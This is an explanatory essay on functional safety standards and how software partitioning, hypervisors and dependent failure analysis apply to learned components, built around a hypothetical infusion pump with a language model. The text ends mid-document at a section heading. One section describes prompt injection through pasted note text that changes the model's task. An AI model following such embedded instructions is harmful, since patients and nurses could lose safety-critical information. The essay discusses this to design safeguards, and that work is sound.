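# When Logical Isolation Counts as Real Separation for Learned Components

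## What standards accept as separation without separate hardware

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with electronic and software systems whose failure could injure people, or whose job is to prevent injury. A modern medical device, car or aircraft runs many programs, only a few of them critical, and developing all of them to the most demanding level is expensive. Functional safety standards therefore let a manufacturer develop the less critical software to a less demanding level if the manufacturer can show that this software will not disturb the critical software. The simplest way to show this is to give each program its own computer. Standards also accept separation that software or configuration enforces on a shared computer, under names such as segregation, partitioning and freedom from interference.

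These rules were developed for conventional programs, whose behaviour engineers write in code. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a neural network that reads X-rays or a language model that drafts letters. A language model produces each output from its context window, the single sequence of text it has to read. An agent is a language model connected to other programs, called tools, that let it act as well as write, such as an email client or a file system. Learned components often share memory, processors, text or training data with neighbouring components. Whether such sharing is compatible with separation depends first on what the standards mean by "separation".

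### The medical-device rule

IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006, and the amendment now in force, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), rewrote the classification rules. A manufacturer assigns the whole software system to one of three safety classes by the worst harm it could contribute to, after taking into account every protection outside the software. Software belongs in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software belongs in class B when the possible injury is not serious, and in class C when someone could die or be seriously injured. The class determines how much work the standard requires. For example, only class C software needs a documented detailed design for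 every unit.

When assigning the software's safety class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical-device regulation, criticises the sentence that sets the probability of failure at 1, because manufacturers overlook the explanation that it applies only to classification. Because classification assumes failure, a good test score does not by itself lower a learned component's class, but protection from outside the component or separation from the critical parts can.

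The standard defines a "software item" as any identifiable piece of a program, from the complete system down to the smallest unit that the manufacturer chooses not to divide. The definition covers control data as well as code, so it seems to include a neural network's weights. An item inherits the class of the system that contains it, and a manufacturer who handles several items as a group must apply the processes required for the highest class among them. The manufacturer can depart from either rule by documenting a reason for using a lower class. LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a vendor of testing tools, describes the standard's example of a class C system split into item X, which has limited safety implications, and item Y, which holds the critical functions. The manufacturer can divide Y again in the same way, as long as no item can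 harm another.

For class C software, the manufacturer must identify any segregation that risk control depends on and state how to ensure that it is effective. The IEC's example, given in a note, is two software items on different processors with no shared resources. The same note allows other means if the software architecture can ensure their effectiveness. An annex is broader still. Its wording, reproduced in *Modularity in Medical Software*, an EclipseCon conference paper about segregation in Java, does not restrict segregation to the physical separation of processors or memory, and includes "any mechanism that prevents some software item from negatively affecting another". There is no list of approved mechanisms. The wording also permits harmless effects, a point on which the aviation literature is much more careful.

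Whether segregation is adequate depends on the risks involved and on a documented rationale, not on mathematical proof. According to EclipseCon, the standard leaves much room for interpretation about which measures are enough. The most concrete guidance comes from Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), which experts from industry and certification drafted and the standard's own working group reviewed. In that document, proving segregation means demonstrating that there are no significant side effects through control flow, data flow or shared resources. The manufacturer first builds the separation into the design and then carries out a safety analysis, such as a fault tree, which works back from an accident to its possible causes, or a failure mode and effect analysis, which works forward from each part that might fail. Tests then have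 to confirm the result, for example by putting the machine under stress while checking that the class C units still work correctly.

Team-NB also reproduces a list of what the tests should be able to rule out:

- a non-safety item changing safety-related data;
- a non-safety item preventing a safety function from running at the correct time;
- a non-safety item modifying the safety-related software itself;
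- corruption of things that both use, such as processor registers and memory access privileges.

According to the same guide, separate operating-system processes are usually an appropriate way to segregate class C items, because operating systems are designed to keep processes apart. This is a low bar by the standards of the security literature, but it comes with conditions. The developer should determine which resources are critical for each class C unit and preferably claim them at startup.

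The Johner Institute is more cautious about software that shares a processor, and its article on segregation considers each risk separately. If the danger to the patient is that all the software crashes and the device becomes unavailable, dividing the code into packages and namespaces is hard to defend as segregation. If the danger is a deadlock, in which two processes wait for each other forever, a separate process on the same processor that detects the deadlock and reacts is probably sufficient. If one component calculates a radiation dose and another reviews the value before accepting it, the two are sufficiently segregated with regard to a wrong value, but not if the first can send something that crashes the second. The institute adds that drawing components as boxes on a slide documents the design but doesn't justify a claim of segregation.

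The radiation example applies almost unchanged to learned components. A neural network might propose the dose, and a few lines of conventional code might check it against fixed limits. If the network simply proposed a wrong dose, the separation could well hold. It would fail if the network produced malformed output that crashed the checker, or used up memory that the checker needed. A claim that two items are segregated is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the type of failure.

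A general-purpose language model from an outside supplier would normally count as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's category that includes off-the-shelf software not developed for a medical device. Team-NB found no explicit requirement to segregate such software, but the general duty to identify necessary segregation still applies in a class C system. The manufacturer also has to specify what the software must do in the device and verify that it does so with a representative set of tests.

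### Lowering the class of a whole system

Segregation lets part of a system have a lower class than the rest, but sources disagree about what is needed to lower the class of the entire system. The Johner Institute's article on segregation, rewritten in November 2024, states that this requires independent hardware. That was correct before 2015. Team-NB considered a control system with a separate protective system and concluded that the control system had to stay in class C because the protective system contained software. Only "subsequent and pure HW protection" could lower the class.

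The amendment removed that restriction. Its note on external risk controls lists hardware, "an independent SOFTWARE SYSTEM", health care procedures and other means, and it lets the manufacturer assign a new class after adding such controls. LDRA also says that a decision tree replaced the old hardware-based reduction. The Johner Institute's own article on safety classes refers to risk control measures external to the software and doesn't mention hardware. The stricter sentence is probably left over from the older rule.

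The amendment does not define "independent", so an assessor could reasonably doubt that a protective program is independent if it depends on the same processor, memory and operating system as the program it guards. The text no longer requires separate hardware, but using it is still the easiest way to avoid this objection.

A second edition will not settle this soon. iTeh Standards' *Health software* (2021) lists an earlier attempt as a dropped project. The committee then started again, and by July 2026, according to the Johner Institute, it had worked through just under 1,500 comments on a first committee draft and was preparing a second draft. The institute expects the final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than the IEC's forecast of October 2028. The 2015 text therefore remains the one to use.

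NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that two levels of process rigour will replace the three classes, with level I roughly equal to class A and level II covering classes B and C. Segregating a class B item from a class C item would then save little work, although members of the German committee have discussed letting manufacturers keep the old distinction within level II. The draft scope in *Medical device software*, a page from the British standards body BSI, expressly includes health software with machine learning. It excludes data quality and the validation of emergent characteristics of AI software, and refers users to other standards for these, which by implication include those written for AI.

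### Industrial systems and cars

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Its central concept is the safety integrity level (SIL), which Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text. Each of the four levels corresponds to a range of permitted failure rates, and a risk analysis determines which level a safety function must reach. Failure is measured as the average probability of failing on demand for functions that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, and as the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use.

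| Integrity level | Failures per demand (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure probability under 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate under 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or more than 3,400 years on one machine. The trials also have to resemble real use. Attackers look for the weakest input rather than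 drawing inputs at random, so a benchmark score is weak evidence of the failure rate under attack.

A developer also cannot claim an integrity level from test results alone. Software faults are systematic, meaning they are faults of specification, design or code that recur whenever the same conditions do. Lundteigen points out that reliability calculations cannot always capture systematic faults. IEC 61508 deals with them mainly through requirements on the development process, and those requirements assume that people specify and write the program.

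The software part of IEC 61508 has an inheritance rule much like the medical one. When software performs functions of different integrity levels, all of it takes the highest level unless the developer shows adequate independence in both space and time. Independence in space means that one element does not change the data another uses. Independence in time means that one element does not make another malfunction by taking too much processor time or locking a resource both need. Alternatively, the developer may show that any violation of independence is controlled. Either justification must be in writing. An annex on non-interference between software elements on a single computer suggests techniques, including hardware memory protection, processes with their own virtual memory, and scheduling in fixed time slices. The annex is guidance, so a developer can argue for other techniques.

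ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines freedom from interference as the absence of cascading failures, where a fault in one element makes another fail, that could violate a safety requirement. An element with no safety rating can share a controller with the braking software if the developer shows freedom from interference; otherwise it must meet the braking software's rating. The standard groups possible interference into timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. The last group includes messages that arrive late, twice, out of order or corrupted.

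Freedom from interference covers only failures that one element causes in another. Two elements can also fail together because of a shared cause, such as a power supply. ISO 26262 treats this common-cause failure separately, and requires its absence as well before a developer may call two elements independent. Two neural networks on separate computers could be free from interference and still make the same mistake because they learned from the same data.

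### Partitioning in aircraft

The most exact account of what separation on a shared computer should achieve comes from aviation. Aircraft traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle. Because these computers shared so little, faults mostly stayed where they arose. Later designs put several functions on one machine, where a fault in one function could affect another. The Phobos I spacecraft was lost this way when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out what a shared computer would need to contain faults as well as separate computers did.

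A partition is a protected share of a computer's memory and time. According to Rushby, partitions control the hazard that sharing a computer adds, which is that a design fault in one function can affect the others. Without partitions, a fault in minor software could bring down a critical function, so the minor software would need the same assurance as the critical function. Partitions do not protect a function from the failure of its processor, a risk it would also face on its own computer.

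Under Rushby's "Gold Standard for Partitioning", a partitioned system should contain faults as well as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines. This is useful to designers, but the idealised system does not exist, so nobody can test software on it. Engineers at the avionics maker Collins proposed a standard that doesn't depend on an idealised system. It requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. As Rushby observes in *Partitioning and Protection*, developers can then test an application with the other partitions empty or filled with dummies, and expect it to run the same way alongside the real software.

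Sharing creates two classes of hazard, each with its own requirement. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, in memory or in transit, or commanding that partition's private devices. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another receives from a shared resource, including the resource's speed and the rate, delay, variability and duration of access to it.

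None of this requires separate processors. The usual mechanism for separating memory is a memory management unit, hardware that checks each memory access against tables controlled by a small trusted program, the kernel. Rushby also discusses software fault isolation, which enforces the boundary in software. A tool examines a program's machine code and inserts a check before every memory reference it cannot establish as safe. One implementation slowed programs by only 4 per cent. A stray particle could still flip a bit in an address after the tool has approved it. Suppose such an event hits any one function with probability *p*, and with probability *q* then spills over into some other function on the same processor. Moving a function from its own processor to the shared one raises its risk from *p* to *p*(1 + *q*). The number of neighbours doesn't matter, because adding neighbours produces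 more hits but makes each spillover less likely to reach this particular function. Rushby judges the increase too small to matter. Safety engineers accept this kind of reasoning, in which they grant that the logical boundary is imperfect and estimate how much risk the imperfection adds.

Certification authorities have found it useful to have a weaker standard than "unaffected". Rushby's slides quote definitions from CAST-2, a position paper by aviation certification specialists. Component X is strictly protected from component Y if no behaviour of Y has any effect on the operation of X. It is safely protected if no behaviour of Y has any effect on the safety properties of X. If Y slows X by a few microseconds because both use the same cache, and X still meets every deadline, then X is safely protected but not strictly protected. X may also be protected from Y without Y being protected from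 X.

The medical wording about "negatively affecting" another item and the automotive reference to a safety requirement are both close to safe protection, while the Collins version of the gold standard is close to strict protection. Safe protection, the weaker test, is easier for learned components to meet because they use shared memory and processors heavily and rarely leave the timing of other components unchanged. But it requires a list of safety properties, and an argument for safe protection can be no better than that list. Engineers can write one for a braking controller, but it is much less clear what the list should contain if X is itself a language model that answers patients' questions.

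### Permitted messages and leaked information

Rushby points out that the "unaffected" test has a gap because aircraft functions are seldom completely independent. Many supply data or control inputs to others, and a partition that receives altitude readings from its neighbour should be affected by them. The test therefore has to allow the effects of intended communication while still excluding unintended ones, and Rushby concluded that it needed further development before it could be used for partitions that interact. The original gold standard avoids this problem by allowing dedicated lines, but it doesn't protect a partition from faulty data sent over them. In the older architecture, that protection depended on the receiving function, which designers could build to detect and tolerate a faulty data source.

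For conventional software, the exemption is tolerable because the permitted messages are narrow. A component that receives an altitude, for example, can check its range and rate of change. But the permitted message to a language model is often free text, which enters the same context window as the developer's instructions and can alter anything the model does next. Two components may therefore satisfy every rule about memory and processor time while one steers the other through a permitted channel. Partitioning can confine the influence to that channel, but the test does not cover how it affects the receiving component.

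Rushby's other limit concerns information that leaks without causing harm. For example, two programs, A and B, might take turns running and share scratchpad memory. Each restarts from a known point, and its developers have verified that it works correctly whatever the scratchpad contains at the start. B could read data that A leaves behind. This is a security violation because information can flow from A to B, and a security analysis has to assume that B might read it. For safety partitioning it is acceptable, because a non-faulty B does not read the data, and nothing that A leaves there can make B malfunction. The arrangement becomes unsafe if A can interrupt B partway through, change the scratchpad and let B resume.

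Security and safety engineers also treat timing differently. A program can signal to another by varying how long it occupies a shared resource. Security engineers who cannot remove such a timing channel often add random noise until it carries very little information, typically less than 10 bits per second. To a safety engineer, the channel is already unacceptable because it shows that one partition can change another's timing, and the noise makes the problem worse by adding unpredictability. Rushby found that noninterference, a formal definition of separation used in security, is too coarse for partitioning because it does not distinguish a legitimate message from a corrupted memory cell. He also found it more subtle than partitioning needs.

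The scratchpad case depends on B's developers having verified that leftover data does not affect B. This is hard to verify for a learned component. If another user's text leaks into a language model's context window, the model has no separate step that excludes it, so the text may change the model's answer and make it wrong. The safety standards permit some leaks because they rely on the receiving program to ignore irrelevant data. A developer who wants the same allowance for a learned component would have to supply evidence that the component ignores such data.

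## Tracing how a learned component can affect another part

Before engineers can claim that two parts of a system are separate, they have to find the ways one could affect the other. The car industry does this with dependent failure analysis, in which engineers review a design on paper, list the ways two parts could fail together and explain what prevents each one. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) has a chapter on the method and an annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures.

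### Dependent failure analysis

Dependent failure analysis covers cascading and common-cause failures. The usual worksheet has one tab for each kind, according to *How important is dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262*, a page from the engineering company Embitel. The engineers choose which elements to compare and explain their choice.

*Freedom from Interference*, an article from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes a chip that carries video from two cameras. The front camera informs braking and steering, so its channel has a safety rating. The rear camera only helps with parking, and its channel has no rating. Engineers analyze whether a fault in the rear channel could reach the front channel through something they share, such as a clock, a power supply or a block of memory. If it could, giving each channel its own is the most effective remedy and the most expensive. A cheaper option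 is for the chip to detect faults in the rear channel and switch it off, but this works only if the designers developed that channel to a safety rating too. The receiving computer can also check the front camera's data for corruption and move the car to a safe state if it finds any.

Checklists help engineers avoid missing a path. *DFA failure initiators*, from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE, lists shared resources such as libraries, the operating system and configuration data. It also lists messages that arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, inputs that several functions use, and problems such as deadlocks and exhausted memory. For designs that rely on two teams writing different software for the same job, it covers whether the teams share tools, staff or even a "social-cultural context", since people with similar backgrounds may make similar mistakes.

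The analysis produces a list of paths and a stated reason why each is harmless. Someone still has to support those reasons with proofs, measurements or tests. The list may also be incomplete, because the choice of elements depends on the analysts' experience. The analysis also doesn't estimate how likely a design fault is. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that the analysis of systematic failures under the automotive standard does not cover their probability. Most mistakes by a learned component are systematic, since they come from its training and not from worn-out hardware.

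### An infusion pump with a language model

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, might run two programs on one computer. One is a dose limiter, written in conventional code. When a nurse enters a rate, the limiter calculates the maximum from the drug and the patient's weight, and rejects any higher rate. The other program is a language model that reads the patient's notes and drafts messages for nurses, such as a reminder that the bag will soon be empty. The model also finds the patient's weight in the notes and passes it to the limiter, so the nurse doesn't have to type it. The model does most of its arithmetic on an accelerator, a chip designed for neural networks.

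In the table, "spatial" and "temporal" have the same meanings as in aircraft partitioning. A value-carrying path is a message that the design permits.

| Path | Type | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Spatial | The model's program cannot write to the limiter's code, data or settings |
| Processor time | Temporal | The limiter meets its deadline however long the model runs |
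| Accelerator | Spatial and temporal | The accelerator can reach only the model's memory, and the limiter never has to wait for it |
| Processor cache | Temporal | The limiter meets its deadline even when the model keeps evicting its data from the cache |
| Context window | Value-carrying | No text in the notes can make the model send a harmful value, message or command |
| Tool calls | Spatial and value-carrying | No tool lets the model change a dose limit, silence an alarm or restart the limiter |
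| Values passed on purpose | Value-carrying | The limiter enforces a safe maximum for every value the model could send |
| Shared base model or data set | Common-cause | The model and whatever checks it do not make the same mistake on the same case |

The developer can close the memory, processor, accelerator and cache paths without knowing how the model reasons. The evidence concerns the operating system and the hardware, and it has to hold even if the model's program does the worst thing it can. Aircraft partitioning already addresses this problem, although accelerators are newer and language models make heavy demands on memory. A hospital server that ran the model for many pumps would add another path to close. Servers often keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process the same opening text twice, and a mix-up there could put one patient's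 information into another patient's message.

Closing those paths is not enough, because the limiter relies on a weight supplied by the model. Suppose the maximum is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour and the patient weighs 50 kilograms, so the limiter should allow 5 milligrams per hour. If the model instead passes on a weight of 80 kilograms, which the notes contain from before a long illness, the limiter will allow 8 milligrams per hour, 60 per cent too much. This can happen even when memory protection and scheduling work correctly, and a check for impossible weights would accept 80 kilograms.

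The designer could close this path by having the nurse weigh the patient and enter the weight, and using the model's figure only to warn of a discrepancy. The limiter would then enforce the same maximum whatever the model sent. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this kind of arrangement a safety envelope. A separate, conventionally programmed component meets the safety requirement by setting limits, and the learned component can optimise freely within them. The pattern works only if engineers can specify the safety requirement completely. They can for a maximum dose rate, but it is hard to see how they could for "a message that does not mislead the nurse".

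The nurse is also a path, which an analysis confined to software could easily miss. A misleading message might persuade a nurse to enter a rate that is below the maximum but wrong for this patient, and the limiter would accept it. Misleading messages could also make the hospital depend on the limiter more often. Suppose the limiter misses 1 excessive dose in 1,000, and nurses across the hospital enter 10 excessive doses a year. On average, one gets through every 100 years. If misleading messages raise that number to 50 a year, one gets through every 20 years, even though the limiter works as well as before.

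The model and the limiter can still fail from a common cause even if the model cannot influence the limiter. The limiter is conventional code, but its table of maximum doses and the model's training data could both contain the same misprint from a drug reference. The model might then recommend the wrong dose and the limiter allow it. The problem would be greater if the manufacturer added a second language model to review the drafts and adapted both models from the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs. Running them on separate computers would not help. Salay and Czarnecki note that developers can vary both the type of model and the training data, but in their example, the models that vote on an answer all learn from the same data, so a gap in that data could mislead the whole group. How much protection a second model adds depends on how often the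 two err together, which later experiments measure.

### When a message changes the task

A wrong input can change a conventional program's result without changing the steps it performs. If the limiter receives a false weight, it calculates the wrong maximum, but it still compares the nurse's rate with that maximum because a programmer fixed that step. The language model has no such fixed step. The patient's notes share its context window with the developer's instruction to draft a message, and nothing outside the model prevents it from following text in the notes as an instruction.

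Suppose a doctor's notes include a line pasted from a hospital template and meant as advice for a clerk: "Summaries should leave out infusion rates." The model may follow it anyway and omit the rate from a message that the nurse needs. Under the Eclipse S-CORE checklist, a safety-related message is trustworthy if it is not corrupted, repeated, lost, delayed, misaddressed or sent under a false identity. The doctor's note passes all of these checks, but it has changed the model's task. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants such text deliberately, and later attack trials measure how often it succeeds.

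Conventional software can have a similar weakness. If a programmer pastes the contents of a web form into a database command, a visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. The programmer can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Developers train language models to prioritize the developer's instructions, but training only makes it less likely that a model will follow instructions in the notes.

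For the limiter, the developer has to show that the pump stays below the right maximum for every number the limiter could receive. A few lines of code and an independent weight may be enough. For the model, the developer would have to show that the message is adequate for every possible set of notes, and nobody has a complete definition of an adequate message. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs the component will meet. They also counted how many of the automotive standard's methods would still apply to a learned component, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied, even if engineers could understand the model's workings. With a specification but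 a model that nobody could interpret, 97 per cent of the testing methods still applied, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods did. A language model that reads free-form notes usually lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable mechanism, so the pump's developer would probably be worse off than in either case.

The developer can reduce the problem by restricting what the model can send. If the model can only choose among eight messages a pharmacist wrote in advance, the notes can affect which message the nurse receives but not its wording. Each choice carries at most three bits, and the developer can examine the consequences of all eight messages. The model could still choose the wrong message, and it could no longer mention anything the pharmacist had not foreseen.

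### Guidance written for AI

The most detailed guidance on separating AI from safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. It sorts uses of AI into levels. At level A, the AI runs as part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, it has no impact on the safety function "due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

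TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards, and class II with additional methods. For class III, no known methods are adequate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, contains the table that combines the two scales. At level D, the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards suffice for all three classes, and the AI may continue to learn while in use. At every other level, the AI must stop learning before deployment, and the table offers no adequate methods for class III. A manufacturer that wants to use a large language model therefore has a strong incentive to claim level D.

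The claim depends on the word "sufficient", and TR 5469 does not define a measure for it. Its example is separation through a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, or a hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual ones. In the pump, either might block the memory path, and a well-configured hypervisor might help with processor time. Neither would stop the model from passing on the wrong weight. "Behaviour control" could cover that, but the developer would have to define the term and persuade an assessor.

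The pump probably belongs at level C in any case. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the model's messages could do that. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) raises the same question. It describes an AI system that helps operators who are refuelling a ship with hydrogen. The system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and then forecasts how the gas will spread. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D because it is not part of the shutdown function. But the AI is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. That would reduce how often the shutdown system has to act, which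 makes the AI level C by TR 5469's example.

Their design also lets the AI and the shutdown system use the same sensor readings. If a sensor wrongly reported a low concentration, the shutdown might not trigger and the forecast might also reassure the operators. The AI would not have caused the shutdown to fail, so the two could still count as segregated, but the forecast would not protect against that fault. In tests on data from a confined channel, the concentration forecasts had an average error of about 0.018, close to the sensors' precision of 0.01, but this accuracy is not evidence that the AI and the shutdown system are separate.

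TR 5469's advice on design is more specific than its definition of level D. A developer can add a simpler back-up that does not use AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within limits, or several models and a component that compares their outputs. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a monitor may run on the same computer as the AI if the two are independent, and may itself use AI if the developer can justify the level of independence. For redundant models, TR 5469 advises varying the teams, the training data, the labelling rules and the hardware. It also warns that simple limits can constrain a model so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, a drawback that the pump's eight fixed messages would have.

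The advice on common causes is weaker. TR 5469 suggests that developers use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal shared errors, but a finite number of runs can only bound their rate, and only for cases like those simulated.

Committees for AI and for functional safety are jointly writing a successor, TS 22440, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for its second part. The first part will contain requirements, the second guidance, and the third examples. The first part's scope, given in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, includes the use of non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, but does not mention a measure of separation. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part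 3* closed on April 11, 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development. Kindermann (2025), an engineer involved in the work, wrote in the message *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that its direction was to bring safety management to AI developers, including control of requirements and configurations and "solid proof of validity of the concept". That would improve the evidence for a separation claim but might not specify how much separation is enough.

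Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its final draft has chapters on architectural measures, training data and safety analysis, but none on separation. It also has a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, so a model that shares a computer with braking software presumably still must meet ISO 26262's requirement of freedom from interference. In 2026 ISO marked the specification for revision and registered projects for a full standard, beginning with definitions in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* and general requirements in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*.

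Some older standards may discourage AI less than people assume. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) states that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, citing a row in a table of design techniques. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives the row's full title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and says it is under review. The row therefore seems to advise against using AI to correct faults in a safety system, and does not address a model that runs beside such a system.

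*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* also states that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, bans AI at high integrity levels, though this may be another broad reading. Salay and Czarnecki describe a less direct obstacle: aerospace standards, like automotive ones, assume that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. Neither a ban nor that assumption sets a test for separating a model from the components around it. Aviation's test is still partitioning, whether the partition contains a learned model or conventional code. In the pump, partitioning would deal with the memory and timing paths, but it would let the wrong weight through as a permitted message.

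## Proofs that kernels and hypervisors keep programs apart

On the infusion pump's computer, the kernel would have to keep the language model from accessing the dose limiter's memory or taking its processor time. If each program has its own operating system, this job falls to a hypervisor, which runs each operating system in a virtual machine. A mistake in either could undo the separation for every program running on it, so the developer needs strong evidence that it works. For one kernel, seL4, that evidence includes a computer-checked mathematical proof.

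### How a kernel separates two programs

Processors have at least two modes. Software in privileged mode can execute any instruction, including those that change memory protection. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks such instructions. When a program needs the kernel, it makes a system call, which switches the processor to privileged mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel set in advance. The program therefore never runs its own instructions in privileged mode. Rushby warns that kernels must handle these entries and exits carefully, and that design flaws in some processors have made this especially difficult.

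Programs use virtual addresses, which the memory management unit translates into physical ones using page tables that the kernel writes. Suppose the limiter keeps its maximum rate in physical page 900. If the kernel leaves page 900 out of the model's table, the model's program has no address that leads there. When the program tries an address not in its table, the processor stops it and returns control to the kernel.

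A hypervisor adds a second set of page tables. *A Virtualized Separation Kernel for Mixed-Criticality Systems* (West, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works in Quest-V, a research system for Intel processors. Each operating system manages its own page tables, but the hardware translates the resulting addresses again using extended page tables, which the operating system cannot change. Each 4-kilobyte page has its own read, write and execute permissions.

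Devices can bypass these protections because a network card or an AI accelerator often reads and writes memory directly, without going through the processor's memory management unit. A program that controls such a device could make it overwrite the limiter's data. The usual remedy is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks each device access against its own tables. Without one, the separation depends on the driver, the program that controls the device.

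The simplest way to divide processor time is a fixed schedule. The limiter might get the first 20 milliseconds of every 100, and the language model the other 80. At the end of the model's slot, a hardware timer interrupts it and returns control to the kernel, whether or not the model has finished. A more flexible method is to give a program a budget, which caps how much time it can use in each period. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) gives the example of a network driver that may use 2 microseconds in every 10, so it can never take more than 20 per cent of the processor, even at high priority. Neither method stops one program from slowing another through a shared cache.

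### Static and general-purpose hypervisors

General-purpose hypervisors such as Xen and KVM decide which virtual machine uses which processor core, move memory between virtual machines and handle signals from devices, all while the computer runs. This makes good use of the hardware, but the hypervisor has to intervene often, and each intervention causes a delay that is hard to predict.

A static partitioning hypervisor assigns cores, memory and devices when the computer starts, and mostly leaves the virtual machines alone after that. Jailhouse and Bao are open-source examples. Quest-V goes further by giving each virtual machine its own small monitor instead of relying on one central hypervisor. Each monitor's code fits in 4 kilobytes, and only about 400 lines are needed after startup, so there are fewer places for errors and less code to verify.

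The drawback of static partitioning is inflexibility. A language model needs much more memory for a long document than for a short one, but it cannot use memory that other partitions leave idle. The partitions are also less separate than they look, because all of Quest-V's monitors run at the same hardware privilege level. West and colleagues acknowledge that the failure of one monitor therefore threatens the others.

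### A formal definition of noninterference

To prove that programs are separate, researchers first need an exact definition of separation. The classic one is noninterference, which the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer introduced for computer security. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, paraphrases it for aircraft computers. Let *w* be any sequence of instructions from programs U and V, and let purge(*w*, U) be the same sequence with all of U's instructions removed. U does not interfere with V if, for every *w*,

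output(V, run(*w*)) = output(V, run(purge(*w*, U)))

In other words, V's output is the same whether or not U runs.

For example, suppose U and V draw on a shared pool of 10 blocks of memory. U takes 3 blocks, and then V takes the remaining 7. If we remove U's instruction, V gets all 10, so U has interfered with V without touching V's memory. If the kernel instead sets fixed quotas of 4 blocks for U and 6 for V, V gets 6 blocks whether or not we remove U's instruction.

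The equation has to hold for every possible sequence of instructions, so one matching pair of runs doesn't prove it. Researchers prove it by examining single steps. With quotas, an instruction from U changes only the number of blocks that U holds, and the result of an instruction from V depends only on the number that V holds. No single step lets U affect V, so no sequence of steps can either. With the shared pool, this argument fails at V's first request, because the result depends on how many blocks U has taken.

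The definition covers both secrecy and safety, depending on which program is U. If U is the limiter and V is the language model, noninterference means that no information about the limiter reaches the model. If U is the model and V is the limiter, it means the model cannot change how the limiter behaves, which is what matters for the pump.

Full noninterference is rare in practice because a program that shares limited resources with another can almost always detect that the other is running, according to MIT's lecture notes *Isolation* (2023). A weaker property, nonleakage, lets program V detect that program U is running but not what data U holds. If U always takes 3 blocks from a shared pool of 10, V gets 7 whatever U's data contains, so V learns nothing about that data. But if U takes one block for each page of a patient's notes, V can work out how long the notes are.

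### Early models of separation

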